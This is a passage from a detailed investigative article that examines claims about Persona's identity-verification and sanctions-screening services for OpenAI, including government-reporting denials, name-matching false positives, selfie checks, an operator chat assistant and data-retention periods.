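In an email to vmfunc late on 18 February, Song wrote that no data Persona processes for OpenAI "is sent to FinCEN or FINTRAC via Persona". He said the connections to the two agencies are for financial institutions, which must use their own filing credentials. Persona has no such credentials, and neither do the vast majority of its clients.

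The point about credentials is the most useful part of this answer because some of it can be compared with Persona's help articles, which Persona wrote for another purpose. The articles tell clients to obtain credentials from FinCEN and enter them before e-filing. Without these credentials, a client can fill in the form but cannot transmit it.

The rules do not prevent Persona from filing, though. The start page of FinCEN's *BSA E-Filing System* has a login for existing filers acting on behalf of their "institution (or client)", which suggests that a service company can hold an account. In Canada, FINTRAC expressly allows a service provider to submit STRs for a client, although the client remains legally responsible. Persona may have been able to get its own credentials, and the claim that it has not done so relies on Song's word.

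Song also doesn't say outright in his email that OpenAI has no credentials, only that most clients have none. vmfunc summarised him as saying that OpenAI doesn't use the integration, which is a fair reading of the denial as a whole but slightly stronger than his words. The phrase "via Persona" also limits the denial, since Song can't speak for anything that OpenAI might send to a government by itself.

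The researchers had not claimed to have found such a transfer. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* lists a direct route from OpenAI's user screening to government SAR filings among the things that the first post did not prove. Song volunteered his denial, which, as vmfunc noted, didn't answer any of the 18 questions in that post. vmfunc told him it was the most important sentence in his reply because it addressed the biggest conspiracy theory then circulating.

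vmfunc had no way to check it from outside, because a filing leaves no public trace. vmfunc's position was that Song had at least put the denial in writing, knowing that it would be published, and that if it proved false it would be a documented false statement by a chief executive.

The secrecy rules give some reason to doubt Song's denial, since they forbid anyone involved in a SAR from revealing it, and a company that had helped to file one could not admit it. The rules don't require a company to issue a false denial, however, and Song made a specific one when he could easily have avoided the subject, because Persona's contracts already limited what he could say about OpenAI. He had a great deal to lose, but his specific denial, the credentials requirement and OpenAI's lack of any duty to file together make it more likely than not that he was telling the truth.

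### Reports that the data were being sent

Some of the confusion began with the researchers. In the full title of their first post, which *OpenAI Non-Announcement* reproduces, they accuse OpenAI, the US government and Persona of building a "machine that files reports on you to the feds". The post did not claim a link between ChatGPT users and those reports, but somebody who read only the title would not have guessed that. In an email to Song the next day, vmfunc wrote that the platform "files SARs directly to FinCEN". The platform does this if a bank has connected it and pressed the button, but the statement is easy to misread as describing what happens to everybody.

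PiunikaWeb was more careful and wrote that the platform "can file" reports with the two agencies. L33tz described an interface for filing them, called it "nothing spectacular" for software of this kind, and correctly explained that the project names refer to partnerships against particular crimes.

DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* went much further. The headline and opening are hedged with words like "accused" and "allegedly". Further down, the article drops the hedging and reports that, according to the researchers, users' identity data go straight to government agencies. By the end, it raises the question of how long the agencies keep the data. Its evidence is code that lets an operator file a report.

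DL News consulted outside experts, who considered the research credible. The one it quotes by name, a pseudonymous researcher called Tanuki42, confirmed that the government web addresses existed and that Persona probably ran the servers behind them. Tanuki42 also said it was unclear what the platform was for and who used it. These comments support the discovery of the code but don't confirm that anybody's data reached an agency.

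The article also dates the code behind these functions to November 2023. That date is for OpenAI's sanctions-screening service, not the server that exposed the code. Combining the two suggests that OpenAI's users had been subject to government reporting for more than two years. DL News quoted Song's statement that Persona worked with no federal agency, but not his denial about FinCEN, which may not have been public when the article was published.

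*The Watchers: Persona Code Leak Uncovers Hidden Surveillance Pipeline*, a blog post on Secure.com, says without hedging that researchers had found a "massive, undisclosed data pipeline" from Persona to the US federal government. It names OpenAI, Discord, LinkedIn and Roblox as companies that use Persona. The researchers had actually found a form and a button, and Persona had already published instructions for both.

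L33tz had the more ordinary worry that when a bank combines facial checks with anti-money-laundering reports, an innocent customer could lose her account because of a mistaken flag. This could happen at any bank that uses Persona in this way, whether or not the customer has ever used ChatGPT.

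## The watchlist service that Persona runs for OpenAI

OpenAI has no evident use for the SAR forms, but it does use Persona's sanctions screening. The screening service, at openai-watchlistdb.withpersona.com, had been online for more than two years when the researchers wrote about it. They suspected that OpenAI was using it to build a secret list of its own users.

### What the public records show

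Anyone can repeat the researchers' checks. The certificate logs show a new certificate for the service's web address every 60 to 90 days for 27 months from November 2023. Shodan lists the service at 34.49.93.177, a dedicated IP address on Google's cloud. vmfunc noted that it was separate from the servers Persona's other clients share. It also did not use Cloudflare, which filters traffic to many websites to protect them from attacks.

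These records show that the address existed and that somebody kept it supplied with certificates. They are weaker evidence that the service was busy, because renewal is usually automatic and can continue on a forgotten server. They don't show what data went in or what happened to them. The exposed dashboard code doesn't show this either, because the researchers never saw the watchlist service's own code.

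The researchers had to infer the service's purpose from its name and its isolation. vmfunc told Song that Persona could have called it "openai-kyc" or "openai-verify" but chose "watchlistdb", which sounds like a database of watchlists. In a passage that L33tz quotes, the researchers argued that a company isolates a system in this way when a breach would do unusual damage. They wrote that OpenAI had moved on from checking people against a federal list to "creating the watchlist of all users themselves". L33tz wrote more cautiously that OpenAI "may have" created such a database.

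The dates also bothered vmfunc. OpenAI's ID checks for developers began in April 2025, about a year and a half after the first certificate, and vmfunc wanted to know what OpenAI had been screening people against until then. Song's first two emails did not mention the service, and vmfunc told him that this silence was "conspicuous".

The evidence for a secret list was thin, though the questions were fair. Any sanctions check needs a database of watchlists to compare people against. Persona had already given an ordinary reason for the separate server in its case study. OpenAI wanted to screen people during signup, when a delay might put them off, and asked for an answer within 100 milliseconds. Persona set up a dedicated cluster in the same region as OpenAI's servers and got the time down to 18 milliseconds.

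The screening was also public knowledge by then. Biometric Update had described it in April 2025, ten months before the researchers published, and quoted OpenAI's Jake Brill from Persona's case study. The case study mentions Sora, the video generator that OpenAI first showed in February 2024, so Persona probably published the case study between February 2024 and April 2025.

Still, few ChatGPT users read the marketing pages of identity-verification companies. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) says that OpenAI collects names and birth dates and that outside providers help it verify age and identity. The policy also lists how OpenAI uses personal data and who receives them, but neither list mentions sanctions screening. vmfunc's complaint that nobody had told users is therefore better supported than the suspicion that there was a list of them.

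### Persona's account of the service

Song replied late on 18 February that the service is a "single tenant deployment" of Persona's watchlist product, which means a separate copy that serves one client. It checks the name, birth date and country that OpenAI sends against public sanctions and warning lists, and returns any possible matches with some details of how close each one is. Song called the service "entirely stateless" and said it keeps no data from the queries, although the lists themselves are stored on the server.

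Song said that clients of OpenAI's size often have their own copy of the service because this makes it more reliable and easier to expand. The dedicated name and fixed address made it simpler to connect the two companies' networks. The case study emphasises speed, which Song did not mention, but his reasons are compatible with it.

Two days later he went further and said that the service's code contained no reference to biometrics of any kind. vmfunc considered this the easiest of his statements to disprove, since it concerns specific code that an auditor might read or somebody might leak. A statement about policy is harder to disprove because a company can change the policy overnight and say that the statement was true at the time.

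The claim about storage is much harder to test because, as vmfunc conceded, a service that keeps records looks the same from outside as one that doesn't. The service also returns its results to OpenAI, and Song's statement, even if it is right, doesn't cover what OpenAI keeps.

Song's account changed slightly in June. In February he had said that OpenAI's watchlist service used "only" a name, birth date and country. In his June summary of the Trail of Bits review, he said the reviewers found no evidence that Persona's watchlist endpoints (the URLs to which clients send queries) do more than compare those three details and an address with public sources. He didn't name OpenAI in this part of the summary, so he may have been describing Persona's watchlist services in general. But he had also said in February that the ordinary version can compare faces if a client turns that feature on, and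 he reported in June that the reviewers found no biometric processing in the endpoints, which sounds more like OpenAI's version. Perhaps that version can accept an address and OpenAI doesn't send one. Song has not explained the difference, and this part of his summary doesn't cover storage.

It is also unclear which lists OpenAI uses, because neither it nor Persona has published the selection. Song put "OFAC/SDN" in brackets after "sanctions and warning lists". The SDN list is OFAC's main list of people and organisations whose property Americans must freeze. vmfunc took him to mean that OpenAI checks only OFAC's lists. But Brill speaks of "international sanctions watchlists", and Persona offers its clients more than 100 lists from around the world, so OpenAI probably uses some foreign ones too.

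### Why a company that is not a bank screens people

Song told vmfunc that businesses outside finance often screen people because of "adjacent laws" and the risk to their reputation. This understates the legal reason, since US sanctions bind those businesses as well as banks. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), everyone under US jurisdiction must obey its sanctions, including all US citizens and permanent residents, wherever they are, and all companies incorporated in the US, along with their foreign branches.

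OFAC requires people to comply with sanctions but does not prescribe how. It encourages each organisation to design a compliance programme that suits its own risks. Screening with software is the most common safeguard. A company that skips it takes a considerable risk, because OFAC can often impose a civil penalty even if the company didn't know, and had no reason to know, that it was dealing with a sanctioned person. In January 2025, the maximum penalty under the main sanctions law was $377,700 per violation. OFAC may be more lenient with a company that had a sensible compliance programme, so screening has some value even when it misses somebody.

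OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) therefore forbid use of its services in embargoed places or by anyone trade law prohibits dealing with. In the case study, Brill says that OpenAI must keep "bad people" off its services to offer AI safely, and that checking for sanctions is one way to do so.

The check's obvious weakness is that it relies on the name and birth date a person gives when signing up. OpenAI's terms require accurate information, but someone willing to break sanctions is presumably willing to give a false name. The check will catch listed people who are careless or don't know they are on a list. It will also stop some honest people whose names match or resemble a listed person's.

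Persona says in the headline of its case study that OpenAI screens "millions of users each month", and elsewhere that the screening covers 225 countries and territories. OpenAI had 100 million active users when it was choosing a supplier. Governments update their lists often, so a user who passed the check at sign-up in 2024 could have been added to one by 2026, but Brill doesn't say whether OpenAI rechecks existing accounts.

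### How a name matches the wrong person

A sanctions check that flagged only exact matches would be easy to evade by dropping a letter from a surname. It could also miss people who weren't trying to evade it, because Arabic and Russian names can be spelled several ways in the Latin alphabet. Screening software therefore looks for similar names, and somebody has to decide how similar a name must be to count as a match.

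Persona has said only that it uses the "standard practice" for this kind of matching, but OFAC has explained how its own free search tool works. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, an archived page from 2020, names two methods: Jaro-Winkler, which compares spelling, and Soundex, which compares sound.

Jaro-Winkler counts the letters that two words share in roughly the same positions. Suppose the words have *a* and *b* letters, *m* of these match, and *t* is half the number of matching letters that appear in a different order. The basic score is:

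```
J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3
```

Words that begin alike then get a bonus. If the first *p* letters are identical, counting no more than four, the final score is:

```
J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)
```

The names Maria and Mario have four of their five letters in common, in the same order, so J is (4/5 + 4/5 + 4/4) / 3, or about 0.87. Because those four letters come at the start, the final score rises to 0.92. Soundex keeps the first letter, turns the later consonants into numbers and ignores the vowels, so both names become M600. If a Maria Costa signed up for a service and a Mario Costa were on a sanctions list, the names would be very close under both methods.

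OFAC's tool shows scores out of 100, and the user sets the minimum score. A minimum of 100 returns only exact matches, and a lower one returns more names. In *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search*, OFAC explains that it added another algorithm in 2021, so today's scores may differ from those the older methods give. OFAC (2014) does not recommend a minimum and says that users must set their own according to the risks they face.

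Details other than her name can keep Maria Costa from being flagged. OFAC's tool looks for approximate matches only in the name field, according to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021). OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm*, the documentation for a widely available screening program, describes an imitation of that tool with an option to lower the name score if the birth dates or countries differ. If Mario was born in 1951 and Maria in 1998, her score may fall below the minimum for a match.

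Some records are incomplete. Brill gives the example of a name and location that match when there is no birth date. He also had to decide whether a partial name should count, and whether the day, month and year of birth must all agree. During OpenAI's trial of the product, Persona adjusted these rules and cut hits by over 40%. That spared many people a needless check, but stricter rules can also let a sanctioned person through. The case study does not report whether anyone tested for that.

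### Why nearly every hit is wrong

Song's figure of more than 99% false hits is easy to confuse with one in Persona's case study, which says that OpenAI screens over 99% of users automatically. The second figure means that fewer than one user in a hundred needs further attention.

Both can be true because sanctioned people are rare. In this invented example, a company screens 10 million people, 20 of whom are on a list. The software finds all 20 and also flags 5,000 other people by mistake.

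| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On a list | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Not on a list | 5,000 | 9,994,980 | 9,999,980 |
| Total | 5,020 | 9,994,980 | 10,000,000 |

Only 20 of the 5,020 hits (about 0.4%) are right, even though the software wrongly flags only one innocent person in 2,000. If better settings removed 40% of the hits without losing any of the 20, there would be 3,012 left, and more than 99% of them would still be wrong. For half the hits to be right, the software could flag no more than 20 innocent people out of nearly 10 million.

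vmfunc took Song's figure as a sign of "how broken sanctions screening is at a fundamental level". I​t may be, but a high share of false hits doesn't prove it, since even a very accurate check would have one when it is looking for so few people. What matters more is how much trouble the 5,000 are put to. vmfunc also wrote that the system "blocks" 99 innocent people for each real hit. That may fit a bank that holds up an account, but a hit at OpenAI can lead to a further check rather than an outright refusal.

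One list entry with a common name can match a great many innocent people. Song's other figure, that 20 list entries cause more than 40% of the false hits, therefore doesn't show that the problem falls on "a small number of people", though he presented it as evidence of this. In the invented example, 40% of the false hits would be 2,000 people, an average of 100 for each of the 20 entries.

Persona has not published the data behind either figure. Both figures cover all its customers and include PEP lists, which OpenAI doesn't use, so OpenAI's own rate could be different. SentiLink, another company in the industry, reports in *What do M. Alvarez, J. Kim, and F. Mohamed have in common?* that 98–99% of a sample of possible OFAC matches from older screening systems were false. The three names in the title belong to real American consumers whom such systems wrongly flagged. SentiLink blames software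 that counts names as a match when only the initials agree or when there are several typing errors. It has a commercial interest in making its competitors look bad, but its figure is close to the one Persona gives for its own customers.

### What happens to someone with the wrong name

Suppose the software flags Maria Costa when she signs up for ChatGPT. The case study does not say how long a manual review would take or whether she could use ChatGPT in the meantime.

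A human reviewer should be able to clear her quickly. OFAC says that a match is not valid if only one of two or more names matches, such as the surname. For closer matches, it tells companies to compare the whole entry with what they know about the customer, including nationality, place of birth and passport number, and to get more information if they don't have enough. On another guidance page, *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?*, OFAC warns that software will flag people who have nothing to do with sanctions and calls human intervention "critical".

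OpenAI may have to ask for a document to get that information. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that, for compliance and security, the company occasionally asks users to prove they are eligible for its services, for example with a copy of a government ID. It makes no exceptions to these requests. The page doesn't mention sanctions, but a possible match is a plausible reason for such a request. Maria Costa, who typed in only three details for the screening, could then have to hand over her passport because of somebody else's name.

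OpenAI's terms allow users to appeal if they believe the company suspended or closed their account by mistake. OpenAI has an online appeal form for people who can't use the link in their notification email. Its help page on deactivated accounts lists failure to complete identity verification as a reason for losing access, but doesn't list a sanctions match, so a user might not learn what had gone wrong. Someone OpenAI turned away at sign-up may also have trouble using the form, because the help page asks for a user ID, which they may not have.

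OFAC advises people in her position to search for their own name with its free tool, take a screenshot of the result and send it to the company with a copy of an official ID that shows how they differ from the listed person. This would help only if she knew that a sanctions match was the problem. If the match came from a foreign list, she would need to search that list instead.

### When a match is real

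A true match can lead to a report to the government. OFAC requires companies to report within ten business days when they freeze a sanctioned person's property or reject a transaction because of sanctions. For instance, if OpenAI found that someone on the SDN list had bought credits for its services, it might have to freeze the unused balance and report it. It is less clear whether turning away a new user who has paid nothing would count as rejecting a transaction.

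OFAC also invites companies to contact it about close matches after doing their own checks. It recommends that they discuss a match with it before blocking a transaction, unless the match is exact or other information confirms it. A company could therefore mention an innocent person's name to OFAC, although one that follows the guidance should have dismissed most false matches by then.

Song's denial to vmfunc covered FinCEN and FINTRAC but did not mention OFAC. The omission is not necessarily evasive, because the duty to report to OFAC would fall on OpenAI, which could report without Persona. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has ever made such a report. Any such report would concern a particular match, and OpenAI would have nothing to report about the millions of people who pass the screening.

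## The 269 checks and the comparison of faces

OpenAI's sanctions screening uses details people type in. Selfies and passports go to a different part of Persona's platform, where the researchers counted 269 verification checks. TheBlaze quoted a line from their first post: "269 checks. for wanting to use a chatbot in 2026."

News reports presented this count as the number of checks run on each person. L33tz wrote that the software performs 269 distinct checks once a user verifies their identity, and Dataconomy wrote that it does so "during a single verification". Malwarebytes wrote only that the software "can perform" them, which is the most that front-end code could show.

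### What counts as a check

Persona's *Understanding Selfie Verification results*, a help article for clients, explains that each check evaluates a specific aspect of what a person submits and ends as passed, failed or not applicable. Some checks look for fraud, while others catch problems such as a poor photo, and failing one of those doesn't necessarily suggest fraud. The figure of 269 therefore counts individual tests, not databases or agencies.

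PC Gamer's *Security researchers claim Persona, the provider behind Discord's UK age verification 'experiment'* reports that the checks fall into 14 types, which are different from the 14 categories of bad news that the platform can also search for. It isn't clear whether the news search is one of the 269 checks, since Fortune included it and Malwarebytes listed it separately. The table covers the main kinds of check and search, however the researchers counted them.

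| Kind | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A photo or file of an ID or other document, or data from an ID's chip | A result for each test, such as signs of editing |
| Selfies | One or three pictures of a face | A result for each test, sometimes with a risk level or estimated age |
| Phone and device | Phone number, email address, IP address, browser and device details | A risk assessment or a result for each test |
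| Government records | Name, birth date, ID number | Whether the details agree with a record, or belong to someone who has died |
| Sanctions and PEP lists | Name, birth date, country, sometimes a selfie | Possible matches, sometimes with a facial similarity score |
| Adverse news | A name | Possible reports about the person, in categories from terrorism to espionage |
| Cryptocurrency | A wallet address | Whether the address is on a watchlist or looks risky |

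The document checks include PDF metadata, hidden information that can show which program produced a file. Persona now advertises hundreds of indicators for detecting forged documents, including traces of editing software and generative AI, so the total of 269 depends a good deal on what counts as a separate check.

Several selfie checks look for repetition. L33tz lists one for a repeated pose and another for a similar background, which seems to compare the picture with those of other users. Such checks could catch somebody who opens many accounts using selfies taken in the same place.

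The government records listed in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* are the US Social Security Administration's death file and Aadhaar, India's national identity system. A match in the death file may mean that someone has stolen a dead person's identity. Risky Business, a security news outlet, adds eCBSV, a service companies use to ask the Social Security Administration whether a name, birth date and Social Security number agree. Companies using eCBSV do send details to a government, but to confirm them rather than to report a suspicion.

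Like a sanctions check, a search for bad news can match the wrong person when people share a name, and someone named in a report about a crime isn't necessarily a criminal. Risky Business also lists analysis of social media profiles. L33tz warns that such automated screening could discriminate by race or political affiliation.

The cryptocurrency checks use Chainalysis and TRM Labs, two companies that trace payments on public blockchains. According to DL News, Persona's clients can also monitor a cryptocurrency address.

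### How two photographs become a score

Ping Identity, another identity company, says its own software finds the face in each picture, along with its position, size and angle. The software then compares the faces, allowing for differences in expression, facial hair and age, and returns a score for how likely they are to match. Comparing the two photographs pixel by pixel would not work, because a change of light or angle alters nearly every pixel.

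Persona's help pages give no formula. Modern systems generally use a neural network that turns each face into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Engineers train the network on many photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. A common measure of how well two lists, *a* and *b*, agree is cosine similarity:

```
similarity = (a1×b1 + a2×b2 + ... + an×bn) / (|a| × |b|)
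```

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. A score of 1 means the lists have the same proportions.

An invented example with only three numbers per face shows the arithmetic. A passport photo gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), its owner's selfie gives (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a stranger's selfie gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). The owner scores 0.96 against the passport and the stranger scores 0.48. If the software requires a score above 0.8, it accepts the owner and rejects the stranger. A higher minimum would reject more impostors, but also more owners who have aged or grown a beard.

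Persona's clients see the result as a level called "Face Comparison Risk", which is "minimal" in the help article's example. Persona's *Selfie Verification* says the software takes three pictures by default, with the person looking ahead, left and right. Persona's *Selfie Verifications*, a page for developers, describes the comparison model as an ensemble, which combines the results of several models. One update reduced false rejections caused by low-quality ID portraits, so a bad passport photo can evidently lead the software to reject its real owner.

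### Politicians and people on sanctions lists

Errors matter much more when software compares a face with a whole gallery than with a single photograph. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, and the gallery holds photographs of 50,000 politicians. If the errors are independent, an ordinary person has about a 39% chance of matching at least one politician.

The researchers' first post suggested a search of this kind when it told chatbot users that the system was comparing their selfies with every politician. In his emails to vmfunc, Song described a narrower procedure. He said the software compares faces only if all three of these conditions hold:

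1. The client has switched the feature on.
2. The person has seen an explicit request to process their biometric data and has consented.
3. The person's other details have already matched an entry on the list.

According to Song, the same conditions apply to sanctions lists and PEPs. The third condition affects accuracy most, because the software then needs to compare the selfie only with pictures of listed people whose details match.

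Song had in mind people like the bank customer in Chicago who shares a name and birth date with a listed stranger. If her bank uses the feature and she consents, the software compares her selfie with a public photograph of the stranger. If the similarity score is low, the bank can dismiss the match without making her wait. The software would not compare the faces if her name matched nobody.

Song argued that the feature "can never hurt and only improve the experience for all parties involved". This is too strong, because a wrongly low score could clear someone who is on the list, and a wrongly high one could make an innocent namesake look more suspicious than the name alone did. The namesake also has to let the company process her face to solve a problem that somebody else's list entry created.

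The consent condition is hard to judge without seeing the request for consent or knowing what happens to someone who refuses. Song said that Persona's compliance staff review clients' plans for many of the more sensitive checks, including how the clients obtain and record consent. vmfunc found the three conditions somewhat reassuring but could not verify them.

Song's conditions may not cover every comparison with a famous face, either. They were for matches against sanctions and PEP lists. *OpenAI Non-Announcement* also lists a check called SelfiePublicFigureDetection, which Song didn't mention. Its name suggests that it needs only the selfie, and it may exist to catch people who hold a celebrity's photograph up to the camera. vmfunc had asked whether users know about public-figure matching, and listed the question as unanswered after corresponding with Song.

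Song said that OpenAI uses neither facial comparison for sanctions lists nor the PEP product. If he is right, Persona does not compare a ChatGPT user's selfie with either list. His answer does not rule out the public-figure check, which might be part of an ordinary selfie verification.

### Whether everyone undergoes all 269

The 269 checks can't all usefully run on one person. Someone who submits only a selfie has given Persona no Aadhaar number, PDF or Social Security number to check. Persona marks a check "not applicable" if it depends on information that the person never supplied. Persona's *Selfie Verification configurations* explains that the client's settings for the number of poses and the choice of ID photo also determine which selfie checks can run.

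These instructions for clients are consistent with Persona's public reply. In March, the company told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks. Song wrote in June that the checks are a menu, that most customers use a small fraction of them, and that none comes close to using them all. According to him, Trail of Bits confirmed that customers configure the checks. Persona also tells people being verified that the business requesting verification sets the requirements.

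Comparing the checks to a menu is slightly too generous, though, because a client that orders a selfie verification gets a bundle of them. Persona's *Configuring Selfie Verification checks* shows clients how to choose which checks a person must pass, and suggests that they can start with the defaults. But the results can also include checks the client did not require, so a check can run on someone's face without being a condition of passing. Persona describes reviewing these additional checks as common practice.

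Persona's example of a selfie verification has five required checks. Its public help pages don't give the total number of checks run on a typical selfie, and refer clients to a list in their dashboard. The claim that every user undergoes 269 checks is false, but an ordinary user may undergo more checks than the client requires.

### What a ChatGPT age check involves

OpenAI says what it wants from Persona but doesn't list the individual checks. A user provides a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Someone who can't take a selfie can use an ID instead.

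The ID must show a full name, a date of birth and a clear photograph. Users may cover the ID number, including a Social Security number. Persona checks the date of birth and compares the selfie with the photo on the ID.

Persona's developer page gives four aims for a selfie verification: to check that the picture is good enough, compare the face with a claimed identity, detect spoofing, and estimate age. When a ChatGPT user submits only a selfie, the software must estimate an age and presumably tests the quality of the picture. It probably also runs a liveness check, which looks for signs that the image shows a printed photo, a recording or a deepfake instead of a live person. There is no ID photo to compare the face with. If the user adds an ID, the software can make that comparison and read the birth date.

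The same page lists two age checks, `selfie_age_threshold_comparison` and `id_age_inconsistency_detection`. Judging by their names, the first tests whether a face looks older than a set age, and the second tests whether the apparent age fits the ID. The researchers had found a similarly named age-inconsistency check in the exposed code. This somewhat supports Harris's claim that Persona had documented its features, but the page doesn't show which of these checks OpenAI uses.

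Some of the more alarming checks lack the data they need here. OpenAI's instructions do not ask for a cryptocurrency address, so the age check gives Persona none to share, contrary to what the DL News headline implied. Persona also cannot look up a Social Security number that the user has covered.

Persona's *FAQ* for Reddit users says that Persona collects only a birth date and the photos a person submits, and uses them to verify age and prevent fraud. Reddit receives the date of birth from an ID or the estimated age from a selfie. The arrangement for ChatGPT looks much the same, but OpenAI could have chosen different fraud checks.

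Device data are harder to rule out. Persona necessarily receives an IP address when someone connects to its verification page. OpenAI's pages on age prediction and compulsory age checks don't say whether Persona also checks the user's browser or device for signs of fraud.

When vmfunc asked which checks were active for OpenAI, Song's answer was mainly about the watchlist service, which handles no pictures. He did not list the checks run on selfies during the age check.

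### The checks that Persona has not explained

SelfieSuspiciousEntityDetection attracted the most attention. PC Gamer quotes the researchers' question, "What makes a face 'suspicious?'", and their complaint that users can't find the answer in the code or get it from Persona. According to L33tz, they also wrote that the software flags someone "based on your face alone". The evidence doesn't establish this, because the check's name doesn't show what it examines. An "entity" could be a face that Persona has seen in earlier fraud, or a mask or screen in the picture. Persona's public page on selfie verifications doesn't mention the check. Harris claims that everything is documented, but only active customers can see the full list of checks with reasons for failure, so the documentation is not much help to the person in the selfie.

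The purpose of two more checks, SelfieExperimentalModelDetection and IdExperimentalModelDetection, is unclear from their names. vmfunc described them as unnamed models running on live biometric data, but one can't tell from the front-end code whether any client uses them. Persona updates its face models often, so it may use these checks to test a new version before release. Song's public statement that Persona does not use people's data to train AI doesn't rule this out, since a company can test a model on someone's selfie without training it on that selfie.

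According to vmfunc, the spoof-detection code can assign a "High Risk" label and recommend automatic rejection. vmfunc asked who had authorised this and how often the label is wrong. Song said that clients control how they use the results, and that Persona doesn't recommend fully automated decisions in all cases, especially for rejections. He did not explain the code's recommendation or give an error rate.

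According to Persona's version history, three successive updates to the liveness model brought "significant false positive rate improvements" and adjusted the risk levels to suit the new scores. Persona gives no figures, and it isn't certain which kind of error the company means. In fraud detection, a false positive is usually an honest person whom the software flags, which is the error vmfunc wanted to know about, but Persona's guide to configuring selfie checks uses the term for someone who passes but shouldn't have.

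If Persona wrongly rejects an adult's selfie during a voluntary ChatGPT age check, OpenAI may leave the teen protections in place. Where the law requires the check, OpenAI may restrict access until the person passes. After a limited number of failed attempts, OpenAI tells the user to contact its support staff. Persona says it can't override a client's decision, so the user has to persuade OpenAI.

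PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 22 February that Song had promised to answer all these points once his team had time to be accurate. He had not done so when vmfunc published the correspondence, and he does not explain the points in his June post on the code review.

### The AI assistant for Persona's operators

The code also contains a connection to OpenAI that is unrelated to checking ChatGPT users. OpenAI apparently supplies a feature for the employees who review cases in Persona's dashboard. The summary in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* describes this feature as a chat assistant, which the code groups with the office tools Slack and Zendesk. L33tz's suggestion that an OpenAI chatbot appears to power "the entire service" therefore looks wrong.

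The same dashboard holds suspicious activity reports and the results of face checks, so it is reasonable to ask what the assistant can read. If an employee asked it to summarise a case, the customer's details might have to go to OpenAI, depending on how Persona built the feature. The researchers told L33tz that the code doesn't show personal data going to OpenAI, but front-end code wouldn't necessarily show what Persona's servers pass on.

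vmfunc records that Persona confirmed the assistant is a productivity tool, but not whether it can see personal details, biometric results, draft reports or watchlist matches. OpenAI's promise that it never receives the selfie or ID from an age check doesn't settle this for a bank's customers, whose documents reach Persona by another route.

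## How long the data are kept and how authorities can demand them

An authority can't get a passport photo that Persona has already deleted, so the retention period matters as much as the legal rules. In a passage quoted by DL News, the researchers asked which was true: OpenAI's "up to a year", the three-year maximum in the code, or government IDs kept "permanently". Separating age checks from identity checks, and photographs from face scans (here, the measurements that software extracts from a photograph), resolves most of the conflict.

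### Which period applies to which data

Song told vmfunc that Persona schedules data from age checks for deletion immediately after the check is complete. vmfunc summarised this as "redacted immediately", but a scheduled deletion may happen later. OpenAI says on its help page about age prediction that Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days. The same limit applies in Italy.

Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated in April, has a stricter default for age checks, which is to delete all personal data as soon as there is an outcome. A client can tell Persona to keep some data longer to deal with fraud, if the person is told this when consenting. Neither company explains whether the seven days are such an exception or just the time that deletion takes, so seven days is the safer assumption for a ChatGPT user. OpenAI itself stores the date of birth or age estimate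 for longer, and the help page gives no deadline for deleting it.

The one-year figure probably applies to OpenAI's identity checks, such as those for developers. Song told vmfunc that OpenAI's one-year policy took precedence over Persona's three-year maximum because it was shorter. OpenAI's help page on organisation verification gives no retention period.

Under Persona's policy, the company destroys face scans from an identity check either when the check is complete or within three years of the person's last interaction with Persona, depending on the client's instructions. A court order or other legal duty can require Persona to keep the scans longer. Verifying again presumably restarts the three-year period.

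The word "permanently" is harder to trace. In *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted an older version of Persona's policy, in which the company promised to "permanently destroy" face scans within three years. Persona didn't mention ID images in that commitment, so the user inferred that it could keep them indefinitely. The researchers may have reasoned the same way.

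Persona's current policy doesn't provide for keeping IDs permanently, but it still sets no fixed deadline for deleting the images, names and document numbers from an identity check. Persona keeps these for as long as the client instructs. In February, Song described the three-year maximum as a limit on how long clients may keep "data", which would include passport photos. In June, he reported that Trail of Bits had confirmed a three-year limit in the code, but he put this under a heading about biometric data, so the limit may not cover the photos. If it does, Persona could settle the question by saying so in its policy.

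| Data | Longest period | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Details sent for OpenAI's sanctions screening | Not kept by the screening service | Song's emails |
| Selfie or ID from a ChatGPT age check | Seven days | OpenAI's help page |
| Face scan used only to estimate age | Until there is a result | Persona's policy |
| Data from OpenAI's identity checks | One year | Song's emails |
| Face scans from other clients' identity checks | Three years after the last interaction | Persona's policy |
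| ID images and details from other clients' identity checks | Whatever the client instructs | Persona's policy |

Clients can choose much shorter periods. Persona keeps the biometric data of Cash App customers for 14 days, according to the payment service's *Biometric Privacy Policy*.

### Who controls the data

Privacy law distinguishes between a controller, which decides what happens to personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. In most of Persona's work, the client is the controller and Persona is the processor. For example, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic decides how long to keep the data, Persona holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform when it needs to.

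OpenAI's arrangement appears to be similar, since its *EU privacy policy* mentions information that users give to "a vendor operating on our behalf" to establish their identity or age. Persona's public privacy page, *Your identity matters. So does your privacy*, tells people to send deletion requests to the organisation that asked them to verify. A ChatGPT user who wants Persona to delete her passport photo early should therefore ask OpenAI.

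Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026) covers the exceptions, where Persona itself makes the decisions about the data, as it does for LinkedIn and Indeed users and for Persona Wallet, which stores a person's details for reuse. These people can send requests about their data directly to Persona. For LinkedIn and Indeed users, Persona may keep face scans for up to three years to prevent fraud, or two years for people who tell Persona they live in Colorado.

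Persona explains on its privacy page that a client can usually see what people submit and may keep it under its own policies. A retention limit in Persona's code can't delete a copy that a client has saved elsewhere. OpenAI says it doesn't receive the images from age checks, but it gives no such assurance on its page about organisation verification.

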